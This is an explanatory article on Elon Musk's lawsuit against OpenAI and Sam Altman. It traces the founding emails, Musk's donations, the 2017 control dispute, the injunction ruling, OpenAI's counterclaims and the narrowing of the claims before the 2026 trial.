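# Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

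## What Musk gave OpenAI, and what he was promised

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, helped found OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015. He gave it tens of millions of dollars and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its co-founder Greg Brockman in a case known as *Musk v. Altman*. He claimed that they had taken his money for a public purpose and then built a for-profit business on it with help from Microsoft, which he also sued. The trial, held in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, ended on May 18 with a verdict that Musk had sued too late. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable trust, which is property that its holders must by law use for the stated charitable purpose for which it was given.

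### The founding, 2015

On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then worked at the startup accelerator Y Combinator (YC), wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested a lab whose technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit". A month later he sent a fuller plan, in which a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", five governors would decide unclear cases, and there would be "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied, "Agree on all". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles emails made public through the lawsuit and OpenAI's posts and is the source of most of the emails quoted below.

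Musk later offered that exchange as evidence that he donated on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. In the pleading containing its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) quoted the line about open-sourcing from it to argue that the founders never promised to publish everything.

Musk had doubts about the structure at first. On November 20 he told Altman it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) opened a blog post titled "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit" with this remark. In context, Musk was making a narrower objection to a plan to pay nonprofit staff partly in YC stock, which he thought muddied their incentives. By December 8 he was drafting the launch announcement himself, and his draft called OpenAI a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns".

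The founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware that same day. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the federal case, quoted from its certificate of incorporation in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The certificate said that the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person", that its technology "will benefit the public", and that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The phrase "when applicable" leaves the directors considerable discretion. In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate to say that the corporation would seek to "distribute" its technology for the public benefit, with no mention of open source.

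The 2016 emails also weaken the idea that Musk was firmly promised openness. On January 2 Ilya Sutskever, the founding team's leading researcher, wrote that it would make sense to be less open as the lab got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. In March Brockman sent him draft answers for a *Wired* fact-checker, which described giving away research as the best approach in the short term but perhaps not later. Musk replied "Sounds good", and his lawyers later submitted that email as evidence for his side. His stronger evidence concerns power and profit. In April 2016 he wrote that AI should be "not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI. Still, none of the emails he submitted from those two years makes a donation conditional on OpenAI's legal form.

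### The money

When Brockman proposed to announce $100 million in funding, Musk told him to announce a $1 billion commitment instead: "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." OpenAI did announce $1 billion. Its tax filings show about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from all donors between 2016 and 2020, according to its motion for summary judgment, a request to win without a trial (OpenAI, 2025).

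*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026) gives the most detailed account of Musk's contributions, which it puts at about $38 million. They included $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for rent on OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. Musk paid just under $10 million of the rent after he had left the board. He made his last payment on September 14, 2020.

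Other totals are higher:

- The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in the March 2025 order, called donations of more than $44 million "undisputed".
- OpenAI's own figure in March 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported it, was less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others.
- Musk's lawyer has said about $45 million.
- The Republic reported $40 million plus four Tesla cars.

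Some of the difference is rounding, and some probably comes from counting different things, since the $38 million is cash and Musk also gave four cars, which OpenAI passed on as bonuses to four employees he had picked. But four cars would not account for a $6 million difference, and Gonzalez Rogers did not explain why her figure fell between one order and the next. The lower figure is the safer one for cash because it came after the parties had exchanged evidence and includes a breakdown.

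The route Musk's donations took also became a legal issue. He first gave to YC.org, which acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor (a charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project still waiting for its own tax exemption). He later gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction immediately, but the sponsoring organization owns the money and the donor can only advise where it should go. Gonzalez Rogers noted that no party had identified an instance of an intermediary failing to pass the money on when Musk asked.

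Musk never signed a document setting terms for any of these gifts. When the judge asked why someone would put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff answered that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust", according to Fortune (2025).

### The fight over control, 2017–2018

By mid-2017 the founders thought donations would not be enough. Sutskever wrote in July that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. He said the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or beats people at most work) might eventually cost up to $10 billion. All four founders began to discuss a for-profit company.

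The emails leave little doubt that Musk took part in this. On July 13 Brockman reported secondhand that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". On August 11, after OpenAI's software beat top players at the video game Dota 2, Musk wrote that it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI".

What Musk wanted from the new company is more disputed. OpenAI says he demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive, and said on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI's account is the only source for the Mars remark, but written records give some support to the other claims. A message between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, a Musk employee who acted as go-between, described him as "fairly non-negotiable" on a stake of 50 to 60 percent. In an email of September 13, Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally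 have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and he sketched a board of sixteen on which his influence would drop to 25 percent, a milder position than the one in OpenAI's summary. Two days later, his wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public benefit).

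The talks broke down on September 20. Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a long email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they told Altman that they did not understand why the chief executive's title mattered so much to him. Musk's answer came nine minutes later:

> Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit.

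Musk said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay"; otherwise he was a fool giving them free money for a startup. Within the hour he added that he was not asking them to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer on offer. Altman replied the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" (OpenAI's blog post gives this reply the same timestamp as Musk's email, but the judge and the email archive both date it to September 21.) On September 22 Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they would not go off and do something else. She reported that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit".

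These few lines are the closest thing to a promise in the emails, and Musk based his fraud claim on them. He says his co-founders accepted his condition while already planning to break it. Brockman's private notes from that autumn, which surfaced in the lawsuit, later provided much of the support for this account. OpenAI called the replies "expressions of present feeling" and argued that Musk had stopped his quarterly payments in August, before the replies. This timing is a problem for Musk because a reassurance in late September cannot explain money he had already given, and can at most explain the later rent. In 2025, Gonzalez Rogers weighed the emails and called his chances of proving a trust or contract "a toss-up".

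In 2026 she also treated it as undisputed that Musk insisted throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". That is hard to reconcile with his September 13 email, unless he thought a company he controlled could be philanthropic.

OpenAI says Musk first proposed absorbing the lab into Tesla in late 2017. On January 31, 2018, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, emailed Musk that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, saying Karpathy was "exactly right". Brockman had meanwhile written to Musk that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", because the moral high ground was its biggest tool.

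The others declined the Tesla plan, and Musk resigned from the board on February 20, 2018, while agreeing to "continue to donate and advise". (OpenAI's motion dates the exit to February 21. Zilis was still reminding him in late March to send the formal notice.)

### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

In the same March email, Zilis told Musk that Altman was working on a way for large companies to invest with their return capped at fifty times their investment. On August 31, 2018, Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for the new entity, and Musk did not respond. In December, Musk told the founders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." On March 6, 2019, Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement, and Musk again did not respond.

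OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company, on March 11, 2019. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control. Musk asked only that day that Altman "be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm". OpenAI adds that Musk declined its offer of shares and raised no objection.

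But Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman told Musk how high the cap was, or that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's assets into the new company. According to testimony on OpenAI's behalf, the cap was "north of $250 billion", and investors would have to receive that much before the nonprofit got a share. In his message to Musk, Altman had written that investors were clear that "they should never expect a profit".

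Microsoft had sold OpenAI cheap computing since 2016. After the restructuring it became an investor, on terms that let it take out many times what it put in:

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Most it could take out |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first, rising 20 percent a year from 2025 |

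The 2019 deal also made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud computing supplier and gave it an exclusive one-year license to sell one of the models, which OpenAI could not open-source during that year. In September 2020, the month of his last rent payment, Musk said publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

In California, a fraud claim must be filed within three years of when the victim discovered the fraud or should have discovered it. Musk filed the federal suit in August 2024. Of the events above, only the $10 billion investment of January 2023 happened in the three years before he filed.

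### What a charitable trust is, and who can enforce one

With no signed agreement, Musk's lawyers needed a legal theory under which emails and bank transfers could create an obligation. Musk pleaded contract claims, but a contract is a bargain in which each side promises something and can sue if the other fails to deliver. A charitable trust was a better fit for a gift because it needs no bargain. California law requires three things: the giver, called the settlor, must intend to create a trust, there must be property to put in it, and its purpose must be charitable. The duty then attaches to the property, and whoever holds it must use it for that purpose.

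For a gift to be conditional, the document making it must expressly provide that the recipient forfeits the property if the condition fails, so that the giver, an heir or a third party can claim it. If the wording is unclear, California courts prefer to find a trust. Musk had no such document and told the court that he did not expect to get the money back.

A plain donation to a charity for its general purposes creates no trust of this kind, though the distinction can be hard to apply. Under the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a scholarly summary of the law that judges often follow, money given outright to a hospital is an ordinary donation, while money given to the hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust. OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts were ordinary donations because every term he claimed to have attached to them was already in its public documents. Musk answered that he had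 given on the terms that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source.

Even when the terms of a charitable trust are clear, only someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, can sue to enforce them. That is normally the attorney general, the state official who supervises charities. A charity's beneficiary is the public at large, so no individual has an obvious claim, and if anyone could sue, charities would spend their money on lawyers. Donors have given their property away, usually for a tax deduction, and traditionally have no more say over it than anyone else. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation based in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it.

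California loosened this rule in 1964, when its supreme court let people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust sue alongside the attorney general. In 2005 a state appeals court allowed a donor that had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA to sue the university's foundation for not filling it properly. The older edition of the Restatement had barred settlors from suing, but the 2012 edition lists them among those who can. OpenAI objected that the California courts had never adopted this change, and that if anyone was a settlor, it was Vanguard, Fidelity and YC, which had owned the money when it reached OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments, reasoning that barring every donor who gives through an intermediary from suing would leave a large share of charitable trusts with little enforcement.

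## The withdrawn state suit, the federal suit and the refused injunction

Musk sued OpenAI twice in 2024, first in California state court and then in federal court. His lawyers filed three complaints that year, and the claim at the center of the 2026 trial, breach of charitable trust, appears only in the last.

### The San Francisco suit

Musk filed the first suit in San Francisco Superior Court on February 29, 2024, against Altman, Brockman and eight OpenAI companies. The *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) alleges that Musk, Altman and Brockman made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015 that OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity, and that it would be open source, holding technology back only for safety reasons.

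Musk's lawyers had no single document that set out the agreement. They pieced it together from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and from emails, chiefly one from June 2015 to which Musk replied "Agree on all". They said Musk's side of the bargain was his money, advice and recruiting, including the phone call that persuaded Sutskever to leave Google. The certificate was weak support for a contract with Musk, since it is a filing with the State of Delaware that never mentions him.

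Musk's lawyers dated the breach to 2023. That year, they said, OpenAI licensed its new language model GPT-4 exclusively to Microsoft, kept the model's design secret while charging for its use, and gave Microsoft a nonvoting observer seat on its board. They criticized OpenAI's earlier conduct much less. They wrote that it had created its first for-profit companies to fund the nonprofit's mission, and they credited it with publishing a detailed paper on GPT-3, the model it licensed exclusively to Microsoft in 2020.

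The suit claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI. This mattered because Microsoft's license covered only technology short of AGI and left OpenAI's nonprofit board to decide when AGI had arrived. In November 2023 that board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, and most of the directors had to leave. Musk alleged that Altman had picked their replacements with Microsoft's approval and that they would never declare AGI, however good the models became. He therefore asked a judge to rule that GPT-4 was AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's license.

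Musk's evidence that GPT-4 was AGI was weak. The model had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and Microsoft researchers had written that one could reasonably view it as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The qualifier "yet still incomplete" undercuts his claim, and exam scores do not establish that GPT-4 met OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which his lawyers quoted: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

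Musk wanted the court to make OpenAI publish its research and to stop it from using the nonprofit's assets to enrich Microsoft or anyone else. He promised to give any damages to charity. His lawyers also made an argument about taxes that persisted after the suit ended. Donors deduct their gifts, so giving a dollar to a nonprofit costs them roughly 50 cents. If a nonprofit can develop a technology and then move it into a company that pays investors, the investors pay about half the cost of the research and taxpayers pay the rest.

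OpenAI (2024) answered on March 5 with a blog post signed by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two other founders. They published several of Musk's old emails to show that he had wanted a for-profit under his control and had accepted that OpenAI would become less open. They added that Reid Hoffman, an investor who later joined the board, covered salaries when Musk withheld funding during the 2017 talks. The post damaged Musk's credibility more than his legal claim. His interest in a for-profit in 2017 does not settle what anyone promised him in 2015, and the post did not discuss whether GPT-4 was AGI.

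Lawyers for Altman and Brockman (2024) responded in court a day later with *Defendants’ Application for Complex Designation*, which requested a judge with experience of complex cases. They wrote that there was "no Founding Agreement, or any agreement at all with Musk" and that GPT-4 was not AGI. They warned that Musk, who by then had his own AI company, would use the suit to get at OpenAI's confidential records. They also wrote that he had never alleged that his donations depended on a specific business plan. That was an overstatement, because Musk had alleged that he gave "on the condition that OpenAI would remain a non-profit".

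Musk dropped the suit on June 11, 2024, a day before a judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and gave no reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Drops Suit Accusing OpenAI of Marring Founding Mission* (2024). AP reported in *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation* that nobody appeared for him in court the next day. The timing suggests his lawyers expected to lose, but they never said so. The suit ended without a ruling on the Founding Agreement or GPT-4.

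### From breach of contract to fraud

Eight weeks later, on August 5, Musk sued again, this time in federal court and with new lawyers led by Marc Toberoff. The second *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) contained 15 claims. In his February suit, Musk had described a deal that OpenAI made in 2015 and broke in 2023. He now alleged that Altman and Brockman had never meant to keep it, and that the nonprofit was "the hook for Altman's long con".

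The leading claim was promissory fraud, which means making a promise with no intention of keeping it. Musk also sued under RICO, a federal law aimed at organized crime that lets victims of a pattern of fraud recover three times their losses. The February suit had relied entirely on California law, but the RICO claim gave a federal court a reason to hear the new one.

Musk could prove fraud without showing that a few emails added up to a binding contract, but he had to prove what Altman and Brockman were thinking when they reassured him, and in 2024 he had little evidence of that. The new theory also fit badly with the old complaint. In February his lawyers had said that OpenAI set up its first for-profit companies to fund the mission, but in August his new lawyers presented the same companies as tools of the fraud. They also toned down the claim that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI,"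 saying only that its technology had "approached transformative AGI."

On November 14, Musk and Zilis (2024) expanded the case again with the *Verified First Amended Complaint*, which brought 26 claims over 107 pages and called OpenAI a "$157 billion for-profit, market-paralyzing gorgon". Their lawyers said they had amended the complaint because OpenAI was now actively converting to a for-profit and had promised investors to finish within two years, because OpenAI and Microsoft were pressing investors not to fund competitors, and because OpenAI's safety practices had become harmful, with researchers resigning and whole safety teams dissolved.

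Each new party was there to support particular claims:

- xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023, joined as a plaintiff because it competes with OpenAI and could claim to suffer from unfair competition. Eight of the 26 claims were about competition.
- Zilis, who had left OpenAI's board in March 2023, sued "derivatively", meaning on behalf of OpenAI itself, to recover what its leaders had allegedly taken from it. Musk did the same in addition to suing for himself.
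- Microsoft became a defendant, accused both of antitrust violations and of aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping someone else commit a legal wrong.
- Hoffman and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive, became defendants because of their links to both companies' boards.
- Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had to be a party to any private suit over self-dealing at a California charity. He had not agreed to join as a plaintiff, so the lawyers named him as a defendant.

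Claim 20, breach of charitable trust, was new. It matched what Musk wanted once OpenAI had begun to convert, because a judge who found that a trust existed could order OpenAI to keep its assets in the charity.

### The request for an injunction

Later in November the plaintiffs asked Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop four things while the case went on: agreements that kept investors from funding OpenAI's competitors; shared directors and the exchange of sensitive information between OpenAI and Microsoft; OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit, including any transfer of major assets; and OpenAI's dealings with companies in which a defendant had a material financial interest.

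Several outsiders filed briefs before the court heard the motion in February 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, took neither side but said she was reviewing the conversion and could go to court in Delaware if she found that it broke with OpenAI's charitable purpose. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed only antitrust law and took no position on the facts. They argued, among other things, that a claim about shared directors does not automatically end when the director resigns. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI safety, supported the injunction. It argued that the public had a strong interest in keeping powerful AI under a charity with a legal duty to put safety and the public first, a duty that a company answering to investors would not have. Gonzalez Rogers discussed none of these briefs in her order.

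The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied all four requests on March 4, 2025. Gonzalez Rogers applied the Supreme Court's standard test, under which a plaintiff must show four things:

1. The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
2. Without the order, the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair.
3. The balance of equities, or of hardship between the two sides, favors the plaintiff.
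4. The order would serve the public interest.

Federal courts in the western states also allow a "sliding scale". A plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if the balance of hardship tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor and the other two conditions hold.

In the fall of 2024, newspapers reported that OpenAI had asked its investors not to fund its competitors. The plaintiffs called this a group boycott organized by OpenAI and Microsoft. A group boycott is automatically illegal, whatever its effect on the market, only if competitors agreed on it with one another. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence of any agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. xAI relied on three news articles, which are hearsay, and admitted that it could not get a single investor to confirm the story in a sworn statement. Altman's sworn statement described a narrower rule,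 under which certain investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made more than a passive investment in a competitor. xAI also could not show irreparable harm, since it had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors.

**Shared directors.** Federal law bars the same person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations. Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until March 2023, and Templeton attended OpenAI's board as Microsoft's observer until July 2024. The plaintiffs first claimed a violation in November 2024, after both had left. They invoked a rule that a defendant cannot escape a suit just by stopping the conduct, since it could resume once the case ended. Gonzalez Rogers held that this rule applies only to a suit that was valid when filed. The alleged wrong had already ended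 by then, and she saw no evidence that it was about to resume, so the plaintiffs had no standing.

**Self-dealing.** California law restricts deals between a charity and companies in which its directors have a material financial interest. It also lists who may sue over them: the attorney general or, if the attorney general is a party, the charity itself, a member, a director, an officer or someone the attorney general has authorized. Musk and Zilis had left OpenAI, and Bonta had not replied to their request for authorization. Gonzalez Rogers held that former members do not qualify, so this request also failed for lack of standing. She dismissed the self-dealing and shared-director claims from the case.

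### Why the judge called the trust a "toss-up"

The request to stop the conversion came much closer to being granted. The issue was whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or a contract. Musk submitted seven emails or exchanges from 2015 to 2017 and posts he made on X in 2023 and 2024.

Some of this was poor evidence of a trust. Angry posts from 2023 are weak evidence of what Musk intended in 2016. In one of the emails, Musk complained that Google's AI lab DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", which has no bearing on OpenAI's legal form. The best evidence was the September 2017 exchange with Altman about staying a nonprofit. But according to the payments listed in Musk and Zilis's complaint, Musk had already paid about $34 million of his $44.6 million before that exchange.

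Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that there was "no evidence" of any commitment attached to Musk's donations. She called the emails "highly suggestive" and noted that Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk about their motives when he seemed upset. But no gift document set out any terms, and OpenAI had evidence that Musk had considered making the company a for-profit. She concluded that his chances of winning were "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

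On the other three parts of the test she sided with Musk, on the condition that a trust existed:

- The public interest would favor stopping a breach, because OpenAI's founding documents dedicated its technology to the public.
- The balance of equities "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs". Altman and Brockman had renounced any intention of using OpenAI to enrich themselves, so it would not be unfair to hold them to its existing form for a short time.
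- The harm would be irreparable. Here the tax argument from the San Francisco suit returned. Gonzalez Rogers had called Musk's claim of irreparable harm a stretch at the February hearing, but she now agreed that there is "significant and irreparable harm" when the public's money pays for a nonprofit to become a for-profit.

This harm falls on taxpayers rather than on Musk, so he could rely on it only if he was suing to protect a public trust. In a footnote, the judge added that his recent offer to buy OpenAI's assets for $97.4 billion undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

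A toss-up sounds like a "serious question", which can be enough under the sliding scale. The judge set out that version of the test but did not explain why Musk failed it, probably because she treated the other three parts as "dependent on" the first. If it is uncertain whether there was a trust, it is equally uncertain whether the hardship tips toward Musk.

Instead of an injunction, the judge offered a trial in the fall of 2025, limited to the conversion and possibly the related contract claims, with everything else on hold. She thought the full case would not be ready until 2027 or 2028. By then OpenAI might have finished converting, which would be much harder to undo than to prevent. Before that happened, an early trial would settle whether a trust existed, without restricting OpenAI on the basis of a few emails. Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, considered the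 ruling a win for Musk despite the denial. In *Injunction malfunction* (Piedmont Exedra, 2025), he said the judge had concluded "that there might well be a charitable trust".

### Did Musk lose for lack of standing?

Many readers of the order thought so. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that Gonzalez Rogers had found Musk's standing uncertain but had essentially said the injunction would be justified if his standing were clear.

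OpenAI challenged Musk's standing to bring the conversion claim, but in footnote 11 Gonzalez Rogers found his standing "sufficient as a settlor given the modern trend in that direction" and refused to dismiss the claim on that ground. The post *A judge has ruled that on the merits Musk is probably correct* quotes the footnote and points out that it is hard to reconcile with the view that standing was the main obstacle. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the confusion arose because the judge rejected other requests for lack of standing in separate parts of the order. Two of the four requests failed for that reason, and she also found that Musk personally had no standing to bring the boycott claim, which left xAI to argue it alone.

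The common reading still has some merit. Gonzalez Rogers limited her finding to "purposes of this motion", and a settlor is by definition someone who has created a trust. As Fortune (2025) noted, if Musk's donations did not create a charitable trust, he would have no standing to challenge the conversion. His right to sue and his chance of winning therefore depended on the same fact, which the emails had left a toss-up.

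## OpenAI's counterclaims and the narrowing of the case

Gonzalez Rogers had offered a trial in the fall of 2025, but it did not begin until April 2026. The two sides jointly proposed December, and on April 4, 2025, the judge split the case into two phases and set the first for trial in spring 2026. Each side then submitted its own list of claims for phase one, and she adopted OpenAI's. That list included fraud, unjust enrichment and several claims against Microsoft as well as the charitable trust claim, which left far more to prepare than the narrow trial she had first offered. The start date later moved from March 30 to April 27.

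### The counterclaims

On April 9, 2025, OpenAI sued back. Its pleading contains two counterclaims (claims that a defendant brings against a plaintiff in the same case), both against Musk and xAI:

- **Unfair competition**, under a California law that bans unfair or fraudulent business practices.
- **Tortious interference with prospective economic advantage**, which means wrongfully disrupting business relationships that would probably have brought in money. OpenAI named its relationships with investors, employees and customers.

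OpenAI described a "years-long campaign of harassment" that began in March 2023, when Musk incorporated xAI without announcing it. Days later he backed a call for a six-month pause on developing AI more advanced than GPT-4. His lawyer then demanded internal documents from OpenAI on behalf of a worried former donor, without mentioning xAI. In November 2023 Musk shared a letter attacking Altman, purportedly from OpenAI employees, which OpenAI called a hoax. OpenAI also counted as harassment the San Francisco suit he had dropped at the last minute, posts on X calling the company "evil" and "a total scam", and his letters urging the attorneys general to force an auction of the nonprofit's assets. It said he had privately told investors not to invest in Stargate, its data-center venture with Oracle and SoftBank.

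Much of this is hostile but ordinary competition. OpenAI based both counterclaims on one act, Musk's offer to buy the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. It cited his earlier conduct mainly as evidence that he would do something similar again unless a court stopped him. OpenAI asked for an injunction against further interference, restitution, damages and punitive damages.

### The $97.4 billion offer

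On February 10, 2025, six days after the injunction hearing, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter offering $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The buyers were xAI and a group of investors, most of them with money in Musk's other companies. The board refused unanimously on February 14. OpenAI gave several reasons for calling the offer a sham:

- The letter contained no evidence that the buyers had the money.
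- It said the price was based partly on OpenAI's financial projections, which OpenAI had never shared with any of them.
- One of the investors, Ron Baron, said on television that he had committed $5 million. He suggested that the point was to get "discovery" and see "behind the wall" at OpenAI.
- Musk's lawyer gave the letter to the *Wall Street Journal* before it reached the board.
- The price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's novel *Look to Windward*.

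The missing financing and Baron's remarks are good evidence. The joke is weaker evidence, because Musk also put a joke in his 2022 offer for Twitter, at $54.20 a share (420 is slang for marijuana), and he completed that purchase.

OpenAI's account of the harm is more awkward. Its restructuring might require a valuation of the nonprofit's stake in the business, and it complained that Musk's offer had artificially raised the minimum. But a higher valuation would hurt the investors, who would have to leave the nonprofit a larger share, and help the nonprofit, which is one of the three OpenAI entities bringing the counterclaims. OpenAI's stronger complaint is that it had to pay for legal and financial analyses of an offer it did not believe was genuine.

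Toberoff replied publicly that the board would have seen how serious the offer was if it had genuinely considered it. Within days of the offer, Musk's lawyers had said he would withdraw it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. That fits both OpenAI's view that he never wanted the assets and Musk's position that the charity should either keep them or get a fair price.

In May 2025 Musk's lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the counterclaims. They argued that the law protects letters to regulators and opposing counsel, according to MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025). They relied on the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which shields people who petition the government, and on California's litigation privilege, which shields statements connected with a lawsuit.

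On August 12, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims, finding them "sufficient" (The Hill, *Judge rejects Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims*). The legal news service Mealey's explained in *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025) that the litigation privilege did not cover Musk's promotion of the offer in the media because it was too far removed from the courtroom. In a ruling of this kind, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers listed both counterclaims for phase two, so the spring trial did not decide whether the offer was a sham.

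### The attorney general, former employees and OpenAI's critics

Bonta, the California attorney general, declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025. His office told Musk's lawyers that it did not see how the suit served California's public interest and that it was concerned Musk wanted OpenAI's assets for himself. Bonta also denied Musk's application for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. From then on, Musk's right to enforce a trust depended on his own position as a donor.

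Twelve former OpenAI employees sided with Musk on the main issue that month. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to accept a brief in which they argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit them. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about agreements that barred departing staff from criticizing the company. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief on May 1 because it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions. Outsiders' briefs are normally for legal argument, and factual claims made in them can't be tested by cross-examination.

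OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, looking for links to Musk. One was Encode, which had supported the injunction. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home during dinner, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had backed Musk in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with him. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on "mission alignment", wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

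Funding from Musk would have been relevant to a counterclaim about a coordinated campaign, but messages about a state bill were less clearly relevant to the case.

### From 26 claims to three

Most of Musk's claims never reached a jury:

| Date | What happened | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The judge dismissed the shared-director and self-dealing claims | 2 |
| April 2025 | She put off the claims about competition and advertising to phase two | 9 |
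| May 2025 | She dismissed five more claims for good | 5 |
| August 2025 | She dismissed three claims that Musk had rewritten | 3 |
| October 2025 | Musk dropped implied contract | 1 |
| January 2026 | Microsoft won on interference with contract | 1 |
| April 2026 | Fraud and constructive fraud fell away shortly before trial | 2 |
| April–May 2026 | Breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting went to trial | 3 |

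Gonzalez Rogers (2025) made the largest cut to the case in phase one on May 1, 2025. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* rejected the idea that a string of emails could form an express contract, a version of the "Founding Agreement" from the San Francisco suit. She let Musk argue instead that the parties' conduct implied a contract.

Musk's false advertising claim failed because he had helped write the statements he said had misled him, and because he had agreed to fund the lab months before they appeared. His claim that Microsoft aided a fraud failed because the alleged false promises ran from 2015 to early 2019, and Microsoft did nothing that could have helped the move to a for-profit until July 2019. The judge dismissed the claims that Musk and Zilis had brought on OpenAI's behalf because the two lacked standing, as she had done with the self-dealing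 claim in March.

The judge also dismissed the RICO claims, holding that developing technology and setting up subsidiaries are not acts of racketeering, but she allowed Musk to revise them. She dismissed the revised claims in August, as Mike Swift reported in *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* (2025). She also dismissed a rewritten claim that OpenAI had broken the duty of fair dealing implied in every contract.

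On October 9, 2025, Musk dropped his implied contract claim as well. OpenAI said he had "jettisoned" his lead claim because he had no facts to support it. OpenAI did not mention that the judge had ordered him to choose between that claim and unjust enrichment, a claim that someone must give up a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. His choice also meant he could not keep his claim that Microsoft had interfered with the contract, because that claim required a contract.

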